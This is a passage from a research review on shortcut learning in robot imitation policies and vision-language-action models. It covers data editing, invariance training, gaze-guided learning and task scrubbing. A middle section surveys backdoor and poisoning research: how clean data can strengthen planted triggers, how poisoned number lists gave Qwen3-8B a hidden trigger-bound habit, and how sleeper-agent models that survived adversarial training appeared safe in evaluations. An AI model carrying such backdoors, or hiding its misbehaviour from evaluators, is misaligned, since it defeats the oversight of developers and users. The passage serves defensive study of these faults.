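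To produce those edits, they split recordings into simple movements. At each boundary, they give the image to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial vision-language model, and ask what else the robot could have done. If the robot turned right into a hallway, for example, the alternative might be going to a door on the left, with the command "turn left". A small policy that has learned only such simple commands generates the movement. They then train a VLA on both the original recordings and the alternative endings. They made 86,000 of these endings for a wheeled robot and 500,000 for a robot arm.

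The wheeled robot attempted 27 instructions five times each in real buildings and a park. Adding up the individual tasks, it succeeded in 68 of 135 attempts, against 23 for a VLA trained without the invented endings, although the paper's summary gives a smaller gain of 27%. The robot arm attempted six tasks ten times each. With distracting objects on the table, it succeeded in 32 of 60 attempts, against 19 for the ordinary VLA, although the paper lists the first total as 35. Without the distractors, the two performed similarly, with 35 and 32 successes. One would expect this if the benefit came from using the instruction, since an uncluttered table leaves little doubt about what to do.

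Performance fell on some tasks. The ordinary VLA always succeeded in moving to the left or right of a pillar, while the new one managed each only once in five attempts. The new arm policy put a mushroom in a pot among distractors eight times out of ten, which the ordinary one had never done, but its successes at putting the mushroom on a plate fell from eight to four. These results are noisy because there were so few trials. Errors in the training data may also have contributed to the declines. Human judges found only about 70% of the invented instructions correct, and the wrong ones were often paired with a movement that would probably have caused a collision.

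All the images in *CAST* come from the robot's original path. When somebody walked in front of the robot, success in one set of daytime trials fell from 63% to 37%. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the lack of off-path images may be one reason, along with the robot's slow reactions. Their edits make a policy depend more on the instruction, but do not teach it which parts of the image to ignore.

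### Choosing the edits that a policy needs

The edits described so far come from a developer's guess about what might mislead a policy. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, instead start with a trained policy and look for the changes that mislead it. They take moments from the demonstrations and redraw them with different surfaces, lighting, nearby objects or a cloth under the target. These changes are meant to leave the correct action unchanged. The team measures "action drift", the average distance between the policy's actions on the original and edited images, after rescaling each part of the action by its usual variation. The rescaling keeps parts with large numbers, such as a rotation in degrees, from dominating the average.

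Action drift is the counterfactual check applied to edits that should not change the action, so any large drift suggests a fault, at least on tasks with only one good way to act. In two simulated cube-handling tasks, drift was computed without running the robot, and conditions with more drift also had higher failure rates when the robot was run, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95.

Picking the edits with the most drift may yield many copies of the same fault. D'urso and colleagues instead choose a set R of at most K edited examples that makes the following sum as large as possible:

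Σᵢ wᵢ · max_{j in R} A(rᵢ, rⱼ).

Here rᵢ describes how edit i changed the action, A measures how similar two such changes are, and wᵢ can give more weight to edits with more drift. Each candidate edit's contribution to the sum depends on how similar it is to its closest match in R, so a second example of a fault that R already covers adds little to the sum.

They retrained the policies with 20 edited examples for passing a cube between two arms and 30 for stacking one cube on another. The table gives average success under the 22 visual conditions used for selection and under new variations of the same kinds.

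| Edited examples added | Passing, known conditions | Passing, new variations | Stacking, known conditions | Stacking, new variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 32% | 4% |
| 20 or 30 at random | 56% | 11% | 60% | 42% |
| 20 or 30 with most drift | 74% | 32% | 63% | 44% |
| 20 or 30 chosen for variety and drift | 96% | 57% | 76% | 48% |
| 500 at random | 100% | 90% | 89% | 57% |

Choosing edits well reduces the data needed, but 500 random edits did better in every column. The advantage over random choice also shrank for stacking under new colours, shadows and object shapes, and in the worst of those conditions policies trained on the selected edits succeeded only 2% of the time. Selection cannot fix a weakness that none of the candidate edits reveal. In another test, the team used all 30 examples for a single kind of change, such as lighting, and each resulting policy still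 failed completely in at least one of the 22 conditions.

### Correcting one shortcut and exposing another

When a policy has learned several shortcuts, correcting some of them may make it perform worse in particular situations. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a set of car pictures in which the background and a nearby object are both cues to the type of car. In training, 95% of city cars appear against a city background, and 95% appear beside a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars are paired with fields and cows at the same rates. Methods that reduced a classifier's dependence on one cue often increased its errors when the other was misleading. Li and colleagues interpret this as the classifier relying more heavily on the other cue.

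In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) offers a different explanation, using a simplified mathematical model. The real evidence and each shortcut raise or lower the score for the right answer by a fixed amount, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. Suppose the real evidence is worth 1 and the background and the neighbouring object are worth 2 each.

| Shortcuts removed by training | Only background misleads | Both mislead |
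|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, right | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, wrong |
| Object | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong |
| Object and background | 1, right | 1, right |

Removing the object shortcut creates a new error when only the background misleads. The background has the same weight as before, but the object no longer cancels it out. The worst case still improves from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never makes the worst case worse, though it can make particular cases worse. Training doesn't need to remove every shortcut, as long as the real evidence outweighs those that remain.

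The same pattern appeared with real photographs. Alavi trained classifiers to recognise types of bird from pictures with a misleading background, a misleading watermark or both. Replacing the backgrounds during training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark misled, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on the hardest group. Varying both features during training raised accuracy on that group to 98.2%. The losses can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on pictures where only some of the other four misled.

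The robot studies don't test every combination of corrected and uncorrected shortcuts. Robot actions may not follow Alavi's additive rule, and early mistakes can lead to situations that no single image would reveal. Still, a higher overall success rate could hide new failures in scenes where one cue used to compensate for another, just as it would hide the results on the pillar tasks in *CAST*.

### When the edit is wrong

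An edit that keeps the original action is valid only if the edited feature is irrelevant to that action, and a feature's relevance can change during a task. D'urso and colleagues note that a shadow that is meaningless at one moment may show where an object is at another. Ameperosa and colleagues left out colour changes when training the robot to stack coloured blocks in a set order, because the colours determine which block comes next. Randomising the colours while keeping the original actions would have taught the policy to ignore information it needed.

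Automatic editing adds the risk that the software changes the wrong thing. In the bird experiment, Alavi deliberately replaced the bird in some training pictures with one of the other type but kept the old label. With backgrounds varied and watermarks left alone, 5% of such pictures lowered accuracy on the hardest group from 93.4% to 63.4%. The watermark agreed with the right answer in 90% of the training pictures. If the bird itself is otherwise always reliable, then in the simplified model, training can tolerate up to 10% bad edits before the watermark becomes the better guide. Allowing for the unequal numbers of the two types of bird lowers this limit to 3%, which fits the measured drop better. The limit is higher when training varies both the background and the watermark.

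Generated edits may also change too little. When Alavi used an image generator instead of exact cut-and-paste edits, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. Accuracy on the hardest group of birds was 78.9%, compared with 98% for exact edits. These results suggest it is worth having a person check a sample of generated edits, even after software has filtered them.

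### Cues that nobody thought to edit

Software can also help find shortcuts that developers have overlooked. Alavi compared descriptions of pictures that a classifier got wrong, or nearly wrong, with descriptions of pictures it got right with confidence. A language model used the differences to suggest possible shortcuts, and Alavi then edited pictures to test whether each one affected the classifier. This procedure identified both the background and the watermark in the bird pictures without being given a list of possible shortcuts.

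Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, change one component of an image model's internal representation at a time, generate the corresponding picture and check whether a classifier's answer changes. They found that a classifier for separating freight cars from passenger cars relied on railway tracks receding into the distance. A person or another "teacher" still has to decide which components are spurious, and the components' automatic names can be misleading. One named "bin" changed the body of the railway car, which is legitimate evidence. After one round of retraining on edited pictures, average accuracy across scenes with and without the tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

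Finding a planted trigger this way would be harder, because a backdoored policy's mistakes in ordinary scenes don't reveal the trigger. None of the robot studies, from *RoCoDA* to the work of D'urso and colleagues, tested its method on a policy with a planted trigger, so their results on lighting, backgrounds and camera angles aren't evidence that these methods protect against an attacker.

Training on an edited scene that pairs a red mug with the right action could, in principle, weaken the link between the mug and failure. But the objects that D'urso and colleagues added to their scenes were all blue, so their edits would probably have missed a trigger that depended on a red mug. More edits without the mug would help little, and in some circumstances might strengthen the backdoor. A developer who already suspected the mug could add it to recorded scenes, measure the action drift and retrain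 on the same images with the expert's actions. These studies did not test whether that would remove the backdoor or only weaken it for mugs that look like the one in the edits.

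## When clean contrast examples strengthen a trigger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding ordinary training data made a backdoor much stronger, so it is not always a harmless response to a suspected backdoor. The title refers to the homeopathic claim that diluting a remedy increases its power. Their experiments used a small image classifier and language models, not control policies, but the classifier's trigger was a visual cue like those in the robot studies.

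Clarke and colleagues started with a classifier already trained on handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they then added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they repeated the training with 9,000 extra images of 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

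Longer training can't explain the rise, because every run had the same number of steps. Each poisoned image therefore came up only about 8 times with the extra images, compared with about 38 times without them. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, because adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

Without the extra clean images, the network classified almost every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, but it also classified 83.5% of the unpatched ones as a 7. This suggests it had mostly learned to label these digits 7 with or without the patch. The clean images contradicted that rule and seem to have left the patch as the best remaining explanation for the false labels. The network then applied the patch rule to other digits too. An ordinary test would have caught the original fault at once but would probably have missed the new one, since the network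 classified at most 0.3% of the other digits as a 7 when the patch was absent.

### A hidden habit in a language model

Clarke and colleagues found a larger effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no words, but earlier research had shown that a model's behavior can pass to another copy of the same model through such data. They trained a second copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The copy trained on this larger set answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

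Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced at most 4.0% German.

The effect depended on three conditions:

- **A trigger that only the poisoned examples contain.** When the team removed the names from all the examples, the rate was 0% in all nine versions they tried.
- **Clean examples of the same kind of task.** Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate to 0%. Replacing half of them weakened the habit without eliminating it.
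- **Enough poisoned examples.** With 100,000 clean lists, the habit appeared at about 500 poisoned lists but not at 400.

These thresholds vary with the model and the training method. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behavior without any clean data once its training set included about 50,000 poisoned lists. With a simpler optimizer, it didn't learn the behavior even from a mixture that otherwise worked.

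Harmful behaviour showed a smaller effect. One set of poisoned examples paired an instruction to do whatever passed the grader with answers that exploited a grading rule. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. Mixing in clean answers under an ordinary instruction raised the rate to 15.7%. A developer who tested a model trained only on the poisoned examples might have judged them nearly harmless.

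### Dividing the blame between task and trigger

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple explanation based on ridge regression, a way of fitting weights to data that penalises large weights. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could explain the bad behaviour, and the penalty determines how the weight is divided between them. Clarke and colleagues assume that the task is a much stronger signal inside the network than the trigger, which is a single name. A small weight on the task is then enough to fit the examples, and the trigger gets little weight. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not produce the behaviour, so adding them shifts weight to the trigger.

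In their model, the share of the behaviour that the network attaches to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty discourages weight on the task and on the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples (q = 1) raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

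Measurements inside two of the German-trained models support this account. The team measured how far each model's internal activity had moved towards the pattern for answering in German. For comparison, an explicit instruction to use German moves the original model by 736. The model trained only on poisoned lists had moved by 100 on prompts with the name Michael and by 51 on prompts with other names. The model trained on the mixture had moved by 600 with Michael and very little with other names. But the formula also implies that training on poisoned data alone should never produce the habit, which is wrong for Gemma, and it leaves out the training algorithm.

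The following example is an illustration with invented data. Suppose that each training example for a robot has two features, task and trigger, which equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. The target y is 1 for the bad action and 0 for the right one. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 chooses the two weights that minimise

Σ (y − w_task·task − w_trigger·trigger)² + w_task² + w_trigger².

The features have the same scale here, so the penalty gives them equal weights when they always occur together. The score for the bad action is the task weight when the trigger is absent and the sum of both weights when it is present.

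| Training examples | Task weight | Trigger weight | Score with trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.995 |
| 100 poisoned and 900 correct without the trigger | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| 100 poisoned and 900 correct with the trigger | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The trigger-free examples hardly change the score when the trigger is present. They remove the bad action from scenes without the trigger, where a tester might have noticed it. They also nearly double the weight on the trigger, which could then affect other tasks. The examples that show the trigger with the correct action lower both weights, because nine tenths of the scenes with the trigger now have the correct action.

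A poisoned robot dataset will often contain plenty of normal demonstrations. The arm in *BadVLA* worked well until the red mug appeared, so it had evidently learned the contrast. In the illustration, adding another 9,000 trigger-free examples to the second row raises the trigger weight only from 0.989 to 0.990. Adding 900 correct examples with the trigger lowers it to 0.100. More trigger-free data is therefore most likely to strengthen a backdoor that the model has only partly learned, and may be useless against one it has learned well.

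Removing an accidental cue such as the dashboard light works because the right action stays the same, so the policy learns to ignore the cue. But if an editor removes a trigger from a poisoned scene and corrects the action, the trigger and the action change together, and the policy learns to rely heavily on the trigger. If the 900 trigger-free examples in the illustration had the same action as the original 100, the trigger weight would fall from 0.498 to 0.001.

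### Correcting the action with the trigger present

An edited copy helps against a planted trigger if it keeps the trigger and is labelled with the correct action. If the trigger is a red mug, a copy without it teaches the policy that the bad behaviour applies only when the mug is present. To teach the policy that the mug is irrelevant, a developer has to keep it in the copy, which they can do only if they already suspect it.

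*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 study of backdoored image classifiers, compared retraining with and without the trigger. The researchers trained each classifier for one more pass on a sample of clean training images, usually a tenth of the original set. In one version, they added the trigger to a fifth of these images and kept the correct labels. This lowered the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label, from 99.90% to 0.29% for handwritten digits and from 97.40% to 0.19% for traffic signs. Retraining on clean images alone lowered the rates only to 93.37% and 95.69%. For traffic signs, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.5% to 90.1% when the trigger was added and to 92.0% with clean images alone.

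Retraining on clean images does sometimes weaken a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* also tested two face-recognition models with backdoors that depended on a few specific neurons. Retraining on clean images lowered the attack success rate from 99.90% to 10.91% in one and from 97.60% to zero in the other. How well clean retraining works thus depends partly on how the model stores the backdoor, which a user who downloads a model is unlikely to know.

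Language models show a similar contrast. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight triggers, each a sequence of three unusual words. They then tried to remove the triggers one at a time by inserting the targeted trigger into 1% of the training texts, followed by the normal continuation. Twenty steps of this training suppressed the targeted trigger, while twenty steps on texts without any trigger left the backdoors in place.

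The correction is less complete when poisoned examples remain in the training data. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained language models on answers with an unwanted trait, under a prompt that asked for it. Replacing up to half of these answers with clean ones, under the same prompt, reduced the trait roughly in proportion to the number replaced. The regression behaves the same way. If 50 of 100 examples with the trigger have the bad action, the score with the trigger present is about one half. The retraining sets in *Neural Cleanse* and in Bouger and colleagues' work had no poisoned examples, which may be why the attacks almost disappeared.

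### Training against a trigger nobody has found

A developer who doesn't know the trigger may train on ordinary good behaviour and be misled by a clean test result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, a commercial language model, on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code. Nobody had chosen this format as a trigger. Earlier work had found that training on insecure code alone makes such a model misbehave on a wide range of questions, so the benign data had confined the misbehaviour to a narrower set of prompts.

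Adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them, so in principle it could find the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Hubinger and colleagues tested it in 2024 on "sleeper agents", language models with planted backdoors that stayed dormant until a trigger appeared. The backdoors survived several standard kinds of safety training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they appeared safe in evaluations but could still misbehave. One would expect this if the search found inputs that resembled the trigger but didn't contain it, because correcting the model on them would give it more trigger-free examples.

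Later work suggests that these backdoors do not always persist through further training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the setup with Llama, a family of open language models. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three versions of a large model but failed on the other two. Training the models to talk like a pirate removed it from all three, apparently because the new style carried over to prompts with the trigger. Neither method removed the backdoor from one version of a smaller model. When the researchers trained the pirate-talking models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. The researchers did not retest adversarial training, so their results leave open whether that method sharpens triggers in other models.

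A developer who doesn't know the trigger can estimate it from the model. *Neural Cleanse* searched for a small change that would push images of any kind into a given class. Retraining with the estimated triggers worked almost as well as retraining with the real ones, lowering the attack success rate to 0.57% for digits and 0.14% for traffic signs. When the researchers planted nine triggers for the same label in different parts of the image, three rounds of estimation and retraining brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. The search goes through the classifier's labels one by one, but a robot policy that outputs continuous movements has no labels, so a developer would first have to decide which bad actions to search for.

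Bouger and colleagues suggest planting known triggers and then removing them, in the hope that this also removes unknown ones. In one Llama model, removing a trigger for switching to German also suppressed a trigger for switching to French, but removing a trigger that produced a fixed sentence left the French one almost intact. All the triggers in these tests had the same three-word form, so the model may partly have learned to ignore that form. When the team replaced one of them with a row of owl emojis, removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji trigger, but removing the emoji trigger did weaken the French one. A patch of pixels and a red mug may differ at least as much as words and emojis, so a robot that has learned to ignore one could still fail when it sees the other.

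## Training policies to ignore irrelevant features

Editing scenes and adding contrast examples change a policy's training data. A developer can also keep the scenes as they are and change the training procedure, by penalising the use of irrelevant features or hiding parts of the input. The aim is invariance, meaning that the policy's action stays the same when irrelevant features change. Ordinary demonstrations don't show which features are irrelevant, so most of these methods need more information, such as a comparison between datasets or a record of where the expert was looking.

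### Comparing environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses differences between datasets. Its example is a classifier trained on pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The classifier can do well by recognising the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. Grass is a strong clue in both countries, but its strength varies, while a cow's shape is an equally good clue in both. Shuffling the pictures together hides that difference, so invariant risk minimisation keeps the two sets apart, as separate "environments", and looks for features for which the same prediction rule works best in each.

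Let Φ be the part of a network that turns an image into features, w the part that turns features into a prediction, and Rₑ the average error in environment e. The method looks for the Φ and w with the smallest total error,

Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ),

on the condition that w is the best possible rule for those features in each environment taken separately. (The symbol ∘ means applying Φ first and then w.) Checking this condition requires solving a separate training problem for every environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. The practical version minimises

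Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here Φ produces the whole prediction, and w is a single number that scales it. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

In one of the paper's examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, much as a pedestrian causes braking, which turns on the dashboard light. The noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs weights X₁ by 0.09 and X₂ by 0.91 in the first environment, and by 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both. The rule based on the cause is therefore invariant, although X₂ predicts Y more closely.

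The strength of the spurious correlation has to differ between environments. Splitting one dataset randomly in half does not work, because the correlation is equally strong in both halves, and splitting it by an arbitrary feature can create new spurious correlations. For linear prediction from d inputs, the guarantee in the paper requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where r is the number of independent features that Φ keeps. With ten inputs and five features, that means eight environments. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar guarantee for non-linear networks.

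Even training in many environments might not stop the policy from relying on the brake light. If the light works in every car, it accompanies braking equally reliably in every environment, so the method has no basis for rejecting it. The developer would need recordings from cars with a broken light.

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) adds the penalty to the discriminator's training in methods such as GAIL. These methods train the discriminator, a second network, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and reward the policy for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If the discriminator relies on an irrelevant feature, the policy gets rewarded for reproducing that feature. Ovinnikov and Buhmann assume that the data come from varied settings, either because several experts contributed or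 because the data include attempts by earlier versions of the policy.

In a simulated walking task, the penalty nearly doubled the score of a four-legged robot, from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. A different penalty, unrelated to environments, raised it to 3,292, so about half of the gain may come from restraining the discriminator in any way. On a simple navigation task, the penalised version did better than the ordinary one in only 16 of 32 combinations of settings, although the paper reports a consistent benefit. The policies in both tasks received positions and movements instead of camera images, so the results are weak evidence about visual cues.

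### Hiding objects at random

A developer can hide parts of the image during training, instead of comparing environments, so that the policy can't rely on any one part. Hiding single pixels or small patches does little, because the rest of the object remains visible. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) presents OREO, a method that hides whole objects instead.

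OREO first trains a network to compress each image into a grid of codes, chosen from a list of 512, and to reconstruct the image from them. Parts of an image with similar content, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same or similar codes. During policy training, but not afterward, OREO picks about half of the codes at random for each image and sets the features to zero wherever those codes occur. The policy must predict the expert's action from the remaining features.

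Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance, OREO averaged 105.6%, against 73.2% for ordinary behavioural cloning. Hiding random blocks of features raised the average to 91.7%, so more than half of OREO's gain did not depend on finding objects. The median score rose less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, because a few games account for much of the average. In a driving simulator, OREO raised success on routes with one turn from 43% to 70%, and on longer routes with moving obstacles from 18% to 30%.

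Hiding objects at random discourages the policy from relying on only one of them, but the policy can still use the printed action whenever it is visible. For their two-armed robot, Chen and colleagues used a version of de Haan and colleagues' search called Causal-ACT, which goes further by choosing one mask after training and keeping it. With the distracting cubes gone, the mask barely changed how often the robot touched the red cube, but the robot lifted it 84% of the time, up from 54% without the mask. The mask also raised success in the original scene from 89% to 96%.

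With 153,600 features to switch on or off, the search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. The chosen mask also stays the same throughout the task, which may have worked in an experiment where the distracting cubes never moved but would work less well in a cluttered kitchen.

### Marking what matters

An expert's eyes provide more direct evidence of what the expert is using. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator. They turn each recording into a map that is bright around the points the person looked at, including points from slightly earlier and later frames. The training loss is

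L = L_cloning + λ · L_gaze,

where L_gaze is the average squared difference between the gaze map and a map of where the policy's image features are most active. The robot doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

The method assumes that irrelevant features don't affect where the expert looks, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that distractions can draw people's gaze. Following the gaze map also doesn't ensure good behaviour, since a policy that always takes the same action is unaffected by distractions. The loss therefore still needs the cloning term.

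*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model. The model summarises the task from a sample of frames and lists the objects that might appear. Other software tracks those objects, and the model then selects the ones that matter for the expert's action at that point, such as a pedestrian in the road but not one on the pavement. Training penalises activity in the policy's image features away from the selected objects. The selection stays fixed until an object enters or leaves the view, so the method can miss an already visible pedestrian who steps into the road.

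On a real robot arm with unrelated objects in the background, Gong and colleagues' policy lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 attempts, against 1 of 10 for ordinary cloning, and pulled a pot in 6 of 10, against none. Without the added objects, it succeeded 7 times against 5 on the carrot and 8 against 2 on the pot. The small gap on the carrot task without clutter suggests that, on that task at least, most of the benefit came from ignoring the clutter.

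People can also explain directly what they are paying attention to. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) show why a robot may need such an explanation. Suppose a bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of a cup. A policy can find the cup by locating it directly, by locating the bowl and adding 10 cm, or by averaging the two estimates. All three rules fit the demonstrations perfectly, and more demonstrations with the same arrangement won't distinguish them. If somebody moves the bowl 20 cm, the averaging policy misses the cup by 10 cm. Dai and colleagues prove more generally that when a linear policy's inputs are perfectly correlated, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data.

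In their method, the teacher attaches small printed markers to important objects and names others aloud. The first stage blacks out the rest of the image, trains a network to output the markers' positions, and trains the policy on the resulting features. The second stage trains another network to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot no longer needs the markers or the spoken descriptions.

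Dai and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pick up a red block. The demonstrations showed the block only on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, the arm almost always picked it up from the centre too, while the comparison policies succeeded less than 20% of the time. But the second stage also used extra images of randomly placed blocks, labelled with the blocks' positions. Part of the advantage may come from those labels rather than from the information that the block mattered. The method also relies on the teacher to name the relevant features.

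### Icons drawn on the screen

Researchers commonly test these methods by printing the last action on the screen, a technique from De Haan and colleagues. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared several of the methods on 15 Atari games, with and without the printed action. The table gives each method's average improvement over ordinary cloning under the same condition.

| Training method | Clean frames | Frames with the symbol |
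|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Both together | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Gaze data helped more when the misleading symbol was present, as expected if it steered the policy away from the symbol. GABRIL still scored lower with the symbol than without it in 14 of the 15 games, and in 11 of them it also scored lower than ordinary cloning did on clean frames. In Demon Attack, GABRIL scored 1,123 without the symbol and 437 with it.

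Gong and colleagues ran a similar test for driving. They drew a red circle and arrows along the top of each frame. The circle imitated a brake light, and the arrows' direction and thickness showed the steering and the previous throttle. The driving score, which has a maximum of 100, combines route progress with penalties for collisions and other faults. They trained the policies on ten routes and tested them on those routes and ten new ones.

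| Version of AutoFocus-IL | Training routes, clean | Training routes, icons | New routes, clean | New routes, icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62.4 | 44.7 | 30.2 | 26.8 |
| Maps from the current frame only | 49.8 | 34.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 |

On clean frames, ordinary cloning scored 47.8 on the training routes and 12.2 on the new ones. Compared with these scores, the full method with icons scored more than twice as high on new routes and slightly lower on the training routes. The version that ignored earlier frames was only a few points better than cloning on clean frames, so much of the benefit depends on information from earlier frames about where important objects were. The full method scored higher than the methods that used human gaze in both conditions, but its lead on clean frames was only about two points, which is small given that each score comes from 20 drives.

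Switching to the new routes lowered the full method's score on clean frames by 32 points, while the icons lowered it by at most 18. Something other than the icons therefore caused most of its difficulty on unfamiliar roads. On the same driving data without icons, GABRIL improved on ordinary cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training set and by 8.5% under new combinations of weather and light.

A drawn-on icon is useful because the experimenter knows exactly which cue is misleading and can compare the same method with and without it. But it is also unusually easy to exclude, because it sits in a margin, covers nothing the driver needs and is clearly not part of the road. Neither a person nor a vision-language model has much reason to mark it as important. An unknown cue may affect the whole image, as a camera angle does, or be a property of the object the robot has to handle. Hattori and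 colleagues' harvesting robot depended on the colour of the tomatoes, and a map that highlighted the tomatoes would not have removed that dependence. Good results with icons show that a method can suppress a cue that lies away from the important objects, but not that it will find or suppress other kinds.

### Scrubbing the task from the image

Attention maps can't isolate some cues, such as a camera angle that reveals the task. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues address this cue in VLAs by attaching a small classifier to the model's image features. The classifier is trained to identify the robot's task from those features, while the visual part of the VLA is trained to make the classifier fail. This makes the task harder to tell from the image, which encourages the policy to use the written instruction.

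Like Xing and colleagues, they trained each policy on two tasks with different visual cues and then swapped the cues. The table shows the results before and after scrubbing. They tested SmolVLA-V1, a variant of a small open VLA, on a real robot that placed a cup.

| Policy and cue | Success with cues swapped | Followed the cue instead | Success with original cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, camera angle | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
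| π0.5, camera angle | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| π0, background | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| π0.5, background | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup colour and background | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

Scrubbing eliminated the shortcut for π0 and the real robot with little loss of ordinary ability. The newer π0.5 kept the shortcut in one of three training runs with the camera cue and lost a good deal of its ordinary ability. Gerigk and colleagues also found that VLAs trained on the same demonstrations differed greatly in how often they followed the cue, so the data are not the only cause of the shortcut.

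After training with scrubbing, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the image features, so the cue had not been erased. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the features kept changing during training and so were less reliable than the instruction. They also tried the more direct method of penalising the action part of the model for attending to the image. This worked on small models, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of swapped tests. Reducing a model's attention to a feature may therefore not reduce that feature's influence by the same amount. This is a reason for caution about GABRIL and AutoFocus-IL, which both act on where a network is active.

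The method needs a label for each task, and the tests covered only two tasks at a time. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the scrubbing strength based partly on success with the cues swapped, a test that a developer can't run without knowing the cue.

### A separate fix for each fault

In November 2026, Guo and colleagues criticised research on causal confusion for treating each form of it separately. Some driving policies learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and others repeat their last action. Policies for robot arms may rely on distracting objects or camera angles, or ignore their instructions. Guo and colleagues argue that each fault "has so far needed its own fix", unless the developer keeps asking an expert what to do, as in DAgger. They add that nobody has shown that a fix for one fault works on another.

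The evidence suggests that these training methods mostly correct specific faults. Banayeeanzade and colleagues designed GABRIL to make policies ignore irrelevant parts of an image, and they say it does not address policies that copy their earlier actions from a history of observations. Scrubbing worked for camera angles, backgrounds and a combination of cup colour and background, but in all of these cases the policy had been following the cue instead of the instruction. Guo and colleagues' solution, which withholds the VLA's intended action from the module that corrects that action, is also specific to one fault. OREO comes closest to a general remedy because it needs no description of the cue. It helped in both games and driving, but its driving policy still failed on 70% of the routes with moving obstacles.

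### A trigger that works everywhere

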